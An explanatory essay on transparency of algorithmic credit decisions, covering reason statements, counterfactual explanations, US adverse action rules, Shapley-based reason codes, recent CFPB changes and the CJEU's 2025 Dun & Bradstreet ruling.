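# Transparency of Algorithmic Decisions: Whether It Can Be Designed In, and Which Kind Each Decision Calls For

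## What it means to make a decision procedure transparent

Algorithmic transparency is the practice of letting people know how a computer-assisted decision is made. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer carries out on data. Lenders, employers, welfare offices, universities and courts use algorithms to score, rank or select people. Some are formulas that a clerk could work through on paper. Others are machine-learning models, which software derives from records of past cases, and even the engineers who built them may struggle to follow how a given input leads to a given output. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed many ways to make such decisions transparent, but they disagree about what each is good for and how much an institution can disclose before its decisions get worse.

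Suppose a lender gives each applicant points for income, payment history, and the age of their accounts, and approves anyone who reaches 600. One applicant gets 150 out of 250 for income, 300 out of 350 for payment history, and 120 out of 200 for the age of their accounts. The total is 570, so the lender refuses the loan.

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know why, or may care only about what to change before applying again. If the applicant sues, a judge needs to know whether the lender used correct data and followed the law in that case. A regulator overseeing thousands of cases might ask whether the scores predict repayment and whether the lender refuses some groups more often than others. People who have never applied may wonder whether lenders should score people this way at all. One document is unlikely to serve all of them. The full table of points would let the applicant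 check their score, for example, but it wouldn't show the regulator how refusal rates differ between groups.

### What an institution can disclose

A decision procedure is the whole route from a person's data to an outcome. For the refused loan, it includes the scoring model, the cut-off of 600, the credit file that supplied the payment history, and any employee who can overrule the score. The affected person is the one the institution decides about, here the applicant. A transparency mechanism is a specific way of making a procedure knowable, defined by what the institution discloses, to whom, and when. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that an institution can release its data sources, its list of variables, the weight of each variable, its code or its error rates separately, and each to a different audience. They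 are objecting to public argument, which often skips these choices and treats an algorithm as either open or secret.

Four common mechanisms would give very different information about the 570 points:

- A reason statement, which is a short list of the main factors behind one decision, would name income and the age of the accounts, because those two lost the applicant the most points.
- A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in the person's data for the outcome to change, might be that an income worth 180 points instead of 150 would have brought approval.
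- A published formula would set out how many points each level of income, payment history and account age earns, so that the applicant could redo the sum and see where the missing 30 points might come from.
- A group audit, which compares outcomes or errors between groups of people, would give figures such as the approval rates of applicants under 30 and over 60, and nothing about this applicant.

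The lender in the example uses a point score, a model simple enough to add up by hand. Such models are common in credit and medicine. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes them as adding up separate points for each feature of a person and comparing the total with a threshold. Anyone with the points table can work out the reasons for the applicant's result and the counterfactuals directly, while a more complicated model requires someone to compute them. A feature attribution divides one score among the inputs and shows how much each raised or lowered it against a chosen baseline. Researchers use the term post-hoc explanation for one that a separate method produces afterward, rather than one read off the model itself.

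People can use such information for recourse, contestation or justification. Recourse is what a person can do to get a better outcome next time, assuming the decision was correct. Contestation means showing that a decision already made is wrong and that the institution should reverse it. Justification is the case for using the rule at all, for everyone it applies to. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski 2026) gives a credit example in which the same information can help with contestation but not recourse. A 55-year-old learns that the lender would have approved an applicant of 50 or younger. This could be valuable evidence of age discrimination, but the applicant cannot become younger, so a suggestion to cancel some credit cards would be more useful as advice.

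Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that seeking recourse and contesting a decision assume different relationships with the lender. Someone seeking recourse cooperates with the lender and trusts that the model worked properly. Someone contesting a decision suspects an error, which the lender may not want to reveal. The burden of proof also shifts. The affected person has to find the flaw in a single decision, while the developer and the institution have to show that the model as a whole is reliable.

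Procedural regularity means that an institution applied the same announced rule to everyone. Cryptographic techniques can sometimes prove this without revealing the rule.

### Why procedures are opaque

Most later writers use the distinction that the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) drew in *How the Machine Thinks* between three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, a lack of technical knowledge, and the character of machine-learning models and the scale at which they operate.

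New York City's school admissions lottery uses priority rules and random numbers to set each child's chance of a place at a given school. Nothing about the mathematics prevents officials from disclosing how the lottery works, but Cofone and Strandburg report that they deliberately keep the details from parents, citing trade secrets and a fear that parents would exploit them.

People who lack technical knowledge can fail to understand a decision procedure even when the institution hides nothing. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) trained a model of loan default that is a single equation, a product of 42 features, each raised to its own power. A lender could print the equation on a refusal letter, but few applicants would learn anything from it, and a busy regulator might not either.

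Complexity is the newest obstacle to transparency in credit scoring. Statistical scoring of borrowers began in 1941, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), and for decades a model came with a table of coefficients that a lender could show to a supervisor. Around 2016 and 2017, new methods improved prediction by combining hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests, but these combined models have no table of coefficients.

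The remedy depends on the kind of opacity. A legal duty to disclose deals with secrecy. Plain language or an expert adviser helps with missing knowledge. Complexity calls for a simpler model, or for a post-hoc method that approximates the complicated one. Institutions may also have reasons to present one kind of opacity as another. Cofone and Strandburg describe lenders, agencies and their suppliers as agents who act on the public's behalf and, like other agents, sometimes prefer that nobody check their work. Cofone and Strandburg would not take a plea of complexity at face value, because the decision-maker chooses the model and therefore how much technical opacity there will be.

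### Whether transparency is a design choice

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. Engineers build software for a purpose, and before an institution uses it, somebody decides, on some grounds, however thin, that it is fit for that purpose. Kroll therefore considers it a category error to call the software a black box, because doing so attributes people's choices to the machine. Makers of aircraft control systems give firm guarantees about how those systems behave, even though they are extremely complicated.

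Kroll describes how to understand a system through its design and goals, by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives the developers rejected and why, and how they tested the result. Outsiders rarely have records of these decisions, so Kroll also describes how to understand a system by measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. The lender in the example could explain why account age earns up to 200 points and why it set the cutoff at 600. An auditor without those records could compare borrowers' scores with their later repayments.

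Design review catches errors that a description of the mechanism would not reveal. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers, because good clothes go with higher incomes. The correlation may be strong, but clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily dress up to get a loan. Competent reviewers would reject the model. Kroll calls it malpractice for a lender to run learning software over whatever data it has without asking what the patterns mean, and then be unable to account for the results.

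This is a strong case for holding institutions to account for their systems. It is less useful to the applicant with 570 points, as Kroll acknowledges. He opposes an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity because, he argues, it overlooks effects on whole groups and often fails to make even the single decision understandable. He also points out that a system can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and that people tend to believe a machine's output.

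The philosopher Elanor Taylor starts from what affected people are owed and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that a lack of long-term loan history made the difference. That is enough for an applicant who wants to do better next time, but one judging whether the refusal was fair also needs to know why loan history counts. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might simply go along with being well off, which seems a much less fair basis for the decision. The applicant is then asking for the kind of reason one person gives another. Müller (2025), in *Deep Opacity and AI*, likewise traces the whole worry about opacity to the fact that people who ask "why?" about a decision want a justification as well as a cause.

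Taylor raises three difficulties with explaining automated decisions. It may be impossible to tell reliably which factors made the difference in a complex model. A model also has no reasons of its own to give. Finally, full explanations would require banks and other institutions to accept more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act against it, however it works internally.

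The first difficulty looks less serious than the others. Huang and Grote note that counterfactual explanations take little computation, do not require anyone to examine the model's internals, and under certain conditions identify the factors that made the difference. With a point score the problem hardly arises. The difficulty about reasons is harder to remove, since no computation on the model can establish that loan history *ought* to count. But Kroll's questions are for people, who have reasons, and someone at the bank chose to include loan history and can defend the choice or fail to. Taylor allows that a system may carry the reasons of the company behind it, but replies that companies usually keep those reasons hidden. This is the deliberate secrecy Burrell describes, which a disclosure rule can change, and Taylor accepts that asking a company for its reasons would be reasonable once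 it became more open.

Scholars still disagree about how much transparency to expect in a single case. If the refused applicant were told only about outcomes, they would learn the approval rates but not what to do next, and Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's control over their own lives. Górski wants more than either side offers and argues that borrowers under EU law should get a legal justification along with any technical explanation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a more modest proposal for cases where explaining each decision is not feasible. The institution would publish stable principles about what its model is for and what it will not do, write short letters of reasons when the stakes are high, and give people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

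### The questions a disclosure has to answer

A normative question is a question about what is right, fair or lawful that a disclosure is meant to help answer. Eight such questions recur in disputes over algorithmic decisions.

| Question | Who tends to ask it | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did they refuse me? | The affected person | The main factors in this case |
| What can I change? | The affected person | Changes within the person's power that would alter the outcome |
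| Is this decision wrong? | The affected person, a lawyer, a judge | The data and the rule behind this case, in enough detail to find an error |
| Did they do the sum correctly? | The affected person, a court | The formula and the inputs |
| Did they apply the same rule to everyone? | Other applicants, a court, the public | Proof of procedural regularity |
| Is the rule acceptable? | The public, legislators | The purpose of the rule and the case for it |
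| Should a professional rely on it? | A doctor, a caseworker | Evidence of how well the system performs |
| Does it disadvantage a group? | A regulator, campaigners | A group audit |

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The lender may have added 150, 300 and 120 correctly under a rule that nobody should accept. It may have applied the same rule to every applicant, yet the points for account age may still count against young people and recent immigrants, who have had less time to build up a record. A group audit that finds no problem doesn't settle an individual complaint either, because, as Huang and Grote point out, a model can perform equally well across groups and still discriminate against a particular person.

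They also doubt that ordinary people can judge whether a model is reliable, since that takes statistical training and access to test data. Experts have to do the testing, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done it properly. For the questions about acceptability and professional reliance, disclosure to specialists may therefore do more good than a letter to the applicant.

The law already ties different duties to different questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds no general right to an explanation in the United States. American lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, while New York City employers who use automated hiring tools must have a bias audit and notify candidates. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. India's Supreme Court held in 2010 that natural justice includes a duty to give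 reasons, and that duty covers administrative decisions regardless of which tools assisted them.

### What transparency costs

A form of transparency is tractable if an institution can achieve it at an acceptable cost in accuracy, secrecy, gaming and effort.

Replacing a good lending model with a simpler one can reduce accuracy. Lumadjeng and colleagues measured this on about 395,000 loans, starting from their 42-feature equation. They used a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model identifies defaulters without flagging too many good borrowers. Guessing would score about 0.10, because roughly one loan in ten went bad. The full equation scored 0.886, and a version with about seven features scored 0.885. Turning those features into a scorecard, with points for each condition that a borrower met, lowered the score to 0.329.

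That last figure should be read with caution, because the researchers deliberately split every feature into "high" and "low" at its median to isolate the effect of discarding the exact amounts. Real scorecards can use better-chosen bands, as the example lender does when it awards from 0 to 250 points for income. Some of the strongest predictors, such as interest received so far, also exist only once a loan is running, so the test is weak evidence about judging new applicants. By contrast, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), which also used data from the American loan platform Lending Club, found that a readable model with a small set of features predicted about as well as an opaque one with all of them. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that the loss of accuracy varies and may often be small. A lender that defends an opaque model as more accurate should be able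 to show the comparison on its own data.

Rivals may copy what a firm discloses, which could weaken the incentive to develop better systems. Cofone and Strandburg think this argument fails when a public agency builds its own tool, because the public has already paid for it, and that it is weak when an agency commissions a custom design, because the contract price can cover the development. The argument is stronger for off-the-shelf products, but even there they would not allow unlimited secrecy. Competitors can usually take an industrial product apart and learn from it, which keeps most trade secrets from lasting forever, but they cannot do this with a scoring system whose results are scattered among thousands of applicants.

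Gaming means behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. According to Cofone and Strandburg, a disclosure creates a serious risk of it only under four conditions:

- The criteria are a loose enough stand-in for what the institution really wants to measure.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- Changing it costs them less than they stand to gain.
- The change improves the score without improving, or better reflecting, their true eligibility.

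The example lender could publish a good deal under this test. An applicant who starts paying bills on time to earn more points has become a better borrower, which is what the lender wants. Nobody can make an existing account older except by waiting. Applicants could game the income criterion, however, if the lender doesn't verify what they report. Where a real risk of gaming remains, the institution can show the sensitive part to an auditor and keep it from applicants. This reduces the harm from both gaming and secrecy, although applicants then have to trust the auditor.

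Of the burdens of transparency, effort is the one institutions can most easily underestimate. Reporting how often a system errs, and for whom, requires knowing the right answers, and a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that developers are better placed than anyone else to estimate error rates, and that a developer with no estimate has given a reason to distrust the system. They add that anyone holding the records can at least count approvals and refusals by group.

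Understanding a model also takes effort from readers, and a version that is easy for one may not suit another. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed several versions of their models to 34 people who worked in finance or AI research. Nearly everyone could tell how a given condition affected the prediction. The finance group most often said they would use a plain sentence in practice, listing what raises and lowers the risk, while the AI researchers mostly preferred rules based on points or on counting conditions. Lumadjeng and colleagues did not ask refused borrowers which version they would choose.

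## Credit refusals in the United States: a short list of reasons

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must be ready to tell them why. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating against women. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, age, religion and other characteristics, and added the duty to give reasons.

The duty to give reasons was meant to make it harder for lenders to turn people away because of race or sex, and to give those they refused useful information for next time. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the legislators' hope that applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". The legislators had in mind reasons such as a recent change of job or too much existing debt. Consumer Compliance Outlook's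 *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* puts more weight on preventing discrimination and describes the notices as a protection against it.

### What a lender has to write

Regulation B puts the Act into practice. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. Lawyers call the refusal an adverse action and the notification an adverse action notice.

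Regulation B requires the lender to give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. A lender cannot say only that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The lender in the earlier example therefore could not write only "you scored 570 and needed 600." The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, offers lenders a model letter, *Sample Form C-3* (2022), for telling applicants that they did not score enough points, but the lender still has to fill in the reasons.

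Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but the bureau's official commentary, the *Comment for 1002.9*, states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders usually stop there. The commentary also requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the lender refused the loan because of the age of the applicant's car, the letter must say so. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot cite an incomplete application as the reason.

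However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" when it means the applicant has not lived at the address long enough.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender uses information from a credit bureau. Since July 2011 the lender has also had to disclose any credit score it used, and the Federal Reserve Board (2011) added this disclosure to the model letters. The lender must also list up to four factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain the score and may have little to do with why this lender refused, so listing them does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and an applicant can receive two lists of reasons for one refusal.

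### Points lost, compared with whom

With a point score, a lender can look for the principal reasons by subtracting the applicant's points from those of another profile, known as the baseline, but the lender has to choose that profile.

A lender can compare an applicant's points on each factor with the maximum possible or with the average among applicants it approves. Suppose approved applicants average 160 points for income, 345 for payment history and 125 for the age of their accounts.

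| Factor | Refused applicant | Maximum | Points lost against the maximum | Average approved applicant | Points lost against that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 150 | 250 | 100 | 160 | 10 |
| Payment history | 300 | 350 | 50 | 345 | 45 |
| Age of accounts | 120 | 200 | 80 | 125 | 5 |
| Total | 570 | 800 | 230 | 630 | 60 |

When the baseline is the maximum, income is the main reason for the refusal and payment history comes last, but payment history is by far the main reason when the baseline is the average approved applicant. The applicant's file, the scoring rule and the cut-off are the same either way. A lender could list all three factors here, but real models often use dozens, so the choice of baseline can determine which factors appear in the letter.

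The maximum is a poor guide to why the lender refused this person, because the average approved applicant also falls furthest short of it on income, by 90 points. Comparing the refused applicant with approved applicants comes closer to identifying the reasons for refusal that the law requires the lender to give.

The CFPB commentary accepts two baselines, the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark and the average for all applicants. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. The maximum is neither of these baselines, and in the example a lender using it would struggle to call its results similar. Yet Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, write in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that lenders commonly compare applicants with a profile at or near the maximum.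 They think a median would be more reasonable.

The reasons given for credit bureau scores are also measured against the maximum score. *Reason Codes 101* explains that even a person with a VantageScore of 827 out of 850 gets a list of what kept the score from being higher.

### Reasons from a complex model

The factors in a more complex model can interact, unlike those in a point score. Heavy use of a credit card might matter little for someone who always pays on time but a great deal for someone who has just missed a payment. Subtraction then no longer gives a single answer, because part of the extra risk comes from the combination of the two factors.

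Suppose a model predicts a 5% chance of default for a reference applicant with neither a missed payment nor heavy card use, 10% with only a missed payment, 8% with only heavy card use, and 25% with both. The refused applicant has both, so the explanation must account for 20 percentage points of added risk. Adding the missed payment first raises the risk by 5 points, and heavy card use then adds 15. In the other order, heavy card use adds 3 points and the missed payment adds 17.

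Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share the gains of a joint effort, settle this by averaging each factor's points over every possible order. The missed payment gets (5 + 17) / 2 = 11 points and the card use gets (15 + 3) / 2 = 9, which add up to the full 20.

Nair and colleagues apply the same procedure to any number of factors. If f is the model's output, usually on a log-odds scale, they split the gap between the refused applicant and a reference applicant into one contribution per factor:

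f(refused) − f(reference) = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K

To calculate each E, the lender switches the K factors one at a time from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's. E is the average change in f when that factor is switched, taken over all possible orders. The lender only has to run its model on mixtures of the two files, which takes eight runs for three factors and 64 for six. It lists the factors with the largest contributions as the reasons in the letter.

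For a point score, this gives exactly the subtractions in the table, which depend on the baseline. Nair and colleagues say their method works with any reference point and recommend no particular one. Shapley values give a fair way to divide the gap between two applicants, but not a way to choose which two to compare.

### How much the answers vary

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much this choice of comparison group matters. Sudjianto had also worked on the Wells Fargo method. The two researchers simulated credit files, trained a model made of many decision trees on them, and set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs, they took 400 refused applicants and compared each one with two groups of 50 people who had only just passed. One group was chosen at random, and the other was the 50 whose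 files the model treated as most similar to the applicant's.

The leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. The leading reason changed for only 7% when the researchers replaced the model's predictions with the true risks, which they knew because they had built the simulation. A lender could plausibly defend either comparison group under the commentary, since everyone in both groups had scored close to the pass mark.

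One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random sample of near-passers also used 53% of their limits on average, so the overdue account became the main reason for refusal. The similar near-passers had all missed payments too but used only 27% of their limits, so card use became the main reason instead. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large.

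The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet in the comparison with the random sample, the age of the credit file was still the second-largest reason for refusal. This happened because the researchers had designed the simulation so that newer files were less risky when card use was high. But a model trained on real data could learn something equally strange. A lender could then comply with the rule by writing "length of credit history", and the applicant would almost certainly think that 24 years was too short.

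Researchers can test which list of reasons is most faithful to the model, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the tests also disagree. One test keeps only the factors in the explanation and checks whether the model still reaches the same result. Another removes those factors and checks whether the result weakens.

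A credit file might contain the same missed payment twice, with either entry enough for a refusal. A letter that mentions only one entry does well on the first test, because that entry alone still leads to refusal, but badly on the second, because deleting it changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that checks how well the contributions predict changes in the score, can disagree about which of two explanations is better. They argue that the setting has to justify the choice of test. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons by Shapley values and found that the purpose and format of the notices supported some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

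### When the lender chooses the explanation

All this leaves a lender with a good deal of freedom. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this is a serious problem when the lender and the applicant want different things. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that expects an applicant to challenge its decision has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge.

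Bordt and colleagues show that such a bank would not need to lie. They applied four explanation methods to the same prediction about the same person and got clearly different accounts of which features mattered. They also trained two models that agreed on 94% of cases and found that the explanations could differ even when both models made the same prediction about a person. In a small constructed example, changing the comparison group moved almost all the weight from one feature to another. None of these explanations was wrong, because a complicated model has no single true reason to check them against.

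An outside examiner doesn't solve the problem. The examiner could check the explanations only by running cases through the model, and Bordt and colleagues point out that someone who can do that would do better to ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly.

Bordt and colleagues show what a lender could do, but they give no evidence that lenders do it. They also wrote about European law. The American rule is stricter in one respect, because a lender may not leave out any principal reason. That rule is quite demanding when the lender uses a point score with a fixed baseline, but less so with a complex model, because which factors count as principal then depends on the method the lender chose. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, although they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict.

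### Whether applicants can use the reasons

Even an accurate list of reasons may not help the applicant. Barocas and colleagues argue that such lists depend on assumptions that often fail outside the model. One is that each factor corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant whose letter gives income as a reason may move to a better-paid job, but this resets their length of employment, a factor the letter may not have mentioned. They could then be refused again after following the advice.

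Another assumption is that increasing a given factor always moves the decision in the same direction. A model might favour people who have been in a job for two to four years over people who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant refused for "length of employment" wouldn't know whether a longer or shorter time would help. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) gives a stranger example, in which a model trained on credit data rejected an applicant but would have accepted the same person if they had asked to borrow 38 more. An applicant who saw "amount of credit requested" on a refusal letter would sensibly ask for less.

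Lenders also retrain their models, so advice can be out of date by the time someone has acted on it. A lender usually sets an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend, and the steps that would get someone an expensive loan may differ from those that would get them a cheap one. The lender chooses which steps to explain, and Barocas and colleagues worry that it will choose whichever earns it the most.

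They see no easy solution. To tailor advice to an applicant, the lender would need to know about their health, family and plans, which would be a serious intrusion. If it instead gave every applicant many different explanations, people could eventually work out the model.

In their defence, lenders can produce a short list for everyone. They reported about 10 million home loan applications in 2023 alone, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Nair and colleagues' method needs no human judgement for each letter and does not require the lender to publish its model. They also recommend building models in which, for example, another missed payment can never improve the score, which would prevent oddities like the larger loan request. They demonstrate the method on a neural network with this kind of constraint.

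This is a reasonable defence of giving reasons, and the disagreement between methods is only partial. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, about two-thirds of applicants kept the same leading reason whichever comparison group the researchers used. But the defence does not justify leaving the comparison group unstated. A lender could choose one in advance, use it for everyone and describe it in a sentence of the letter. The choice would still be the lender's, but it could no longer pick the most convenient group for each applicant, and applicants would know what the reasons meant.

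### Changes at the consumer bureau

The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* warned that a lender could not use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for vague reasons. If it could not give specific and accurate reasons for a model's decisions, it could not lawfully use the model to make them. *Circular 2023-03* added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample checklist. For instance, a lender that cut someone's credit because of particular purchases would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

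The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duty to give reasons stayed in force because it comes from the Act, and the rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors a lender used also remained. Both still applied to lenders with complex models, although the bureau's explicit warning to them had been withdrawn.

A larger change followed on 22 April 2026, when the bureau issued a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B. A policy has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, even though it looks neutral and nobody intended the harm. Since 1977, such a policy could be unlawful under the regulation unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Under the new rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, a neutral criterion breaches the regulation only if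 the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis.

The bureau argues that the text of the Act never covered unintended effects. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, disagrees in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, citing 50 years of consistent interpretation by Congress, courts and regulators. A fair housing group has asked a federal court to strike the rule down. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

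The new rule did not change adverse action notices, as NCLC notes, so someone who is turned down for a car loan still has a right to reasons. But if they suspect that the lender's policy disadvantages people like them, the regulation no longer supports a claim based on the policy's effects, and the notice won't give them evidence of those effects.

### Why the letters cannot reveal a group disparity

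Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from recent immigrants and 1,000 from everyone else. It refuses 300 of the immigrants and 100 of the others, in every case because their accounts are too new. Each refused applicant sees only their own letter, which accurately gives this reason but doesn't show that immigrants were refused three times as often. Even someone who collected all 400 letters could not calculate the refusal rates without a group audit, because the letters leave out the applicants who were approved.

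Researchers can use public mortgage data to compare refusals, and the reasons given for them, by race. Agarwal and colleagues report that in 2023 lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for a standard type of home purchase loan, compared with 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. They cite earlier research in which racial gaps remained after accounting for credit scores, income and debts. In that research, lenders were also more likely to give applicants of colour the unspecified reason "Other" than comparable White applicants.

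Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether language models would treat applicants with identical finances differently. They took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each, changing only the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and, slightly, its relative income. Three of the four models refused the original versions significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was mostly White.

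The models had to choose their reasons from nine standard codes, such as credit history and collateral, none of which refers to the neighbourhood. An applicant whose neighbourhood had changed the decision would have received a letter citing a different reason or "Other". The study used small, freely available models rather than any lender's actual system, and the prompts explicitly stated the minority share, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about real lending.

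Comparing refusal rates can also miss a difference in treatment. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a model that approves two applicants who differ only in their protected group, but counts debt more heavily against one and income more generously for the other. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar difference in practice. Their fourth model refused both versions of an application at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons to the applicant from the minority neighbourhood. An applicant who acted on those reasons would have had more to fix before reapplying, and could not have known that the same finances at another address would have produced a shorter list.

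## A refused phone contract in Austria: what the EU's highest court requires an explanation to contain

An American lender may name a factor in a refusal letter without explaining how it counted against the applicant, but people in the European Union can ask for more. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that someone affected by an automated decision must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The case concerned a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

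### CK and Dun & Bradstreet

An Austrian mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer whom the courts call CK. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal puzzling. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.

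Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city refused. She took the city to court, and Vienna's Administrative Court asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose in practice and whether trade secrets could limit that disclosure. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won. The CJEU interprets EU law but does not settle the dispute, so the Austrian court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose to her.

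The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Lawyers had long disagreed about what that phrase meant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The CJEU has now ruled that this right exists. According to its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand how it used their data.

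The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access. The CJEU ruled that a company cannot meet this requirement just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step. The company must provide an explanation even if the processing is complex.

The lender in the earlier example could probably meet this test in two sentences by listing the three kinds of data it used, the points each earned, and the cut-off of 600. A lender whose model combines hundreds of decision trees could print every branch and still fail, because hardly anyone could follow the result. The court objects to formulas that people cannot understand, so its ruling should not stop a lender from publishing a points table that an applicant can add up.

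A leaflet on how credit scoring generally works would not explain why a customer like CK, who had a good score, failed the check. An account of the procedure "actually applied" should show whether the operator relied on the score she saw and whether it used other data. CK could then use her other rights under the GDPR, including the right to challenge the decision.

The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court might find an explanation clear enough if Dun & Bradstreet told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed something similar eight years earlier.

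### The nearest change that flips the result

Wachter and colleagues wanted to explain decisions without requiring anyone to understand the model. In their example, a refused borrower is told that they earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan if they had earned £45,000. This explanation describes how the outcome depends on facts about the borrower. The researchers hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, while letting companies keep their models secret.

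In Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual explanation, the change is ideally as small as possible, and everything else about the person stays the same. They call the changed situation the "closest possible world", a phrase borrowed from philosophy.

A computer can search for it. Let x be the applicant's data, x′ a changed version of them, f the model and y′ the result the applicant wants. The search looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

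λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows when the changed data miss the wanted result, and the second grows as the changed data move away from the real data. The computer adjusts a trial version of the data step by step to reduce the sum. If the result still falls short, it raises λ, which gives the first term more weight, and searches again.

Someone has to decide how to measure the distance d, since a change of one year in a job and a change of one pound in income are not equally large. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by how much people typically differ on that variable:

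d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median of people's distances from the median. A change counts as large if it would be unusual among the people in the data.

The applicant with 570 points needs 30 more. These could come from income (180 points instead of 150), payment history (330 instead of 300), the age of the accounts (150 instead of 120), or 10 more points on each. The lender could truthfully give any of these four explanations and has to choose among them.

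| Change | Sum of the changes | Sum of the squared changes | Sum after dividing by the typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points more for income | 30 | 900 | 0.75 |
| 30 points more for payment history | 30 | 900 | 2.00 |
| 30 points more for age of accounts | 30 | 900 | 1.00 |
| 10 points more for each | 30 | 300 | 1.25 |

The last column is calculated by assuming that applicants typically differ from the median by 40 points on income, 15 on payment history and 30 on account age. If the lender adds up the points, the four changes are equally near. If it squares the points before adding them, the spread-out change is the nearest, and if it divides them by the typical difference instead, the income change is. None of these measures accounts for whether this applicant could earn more.

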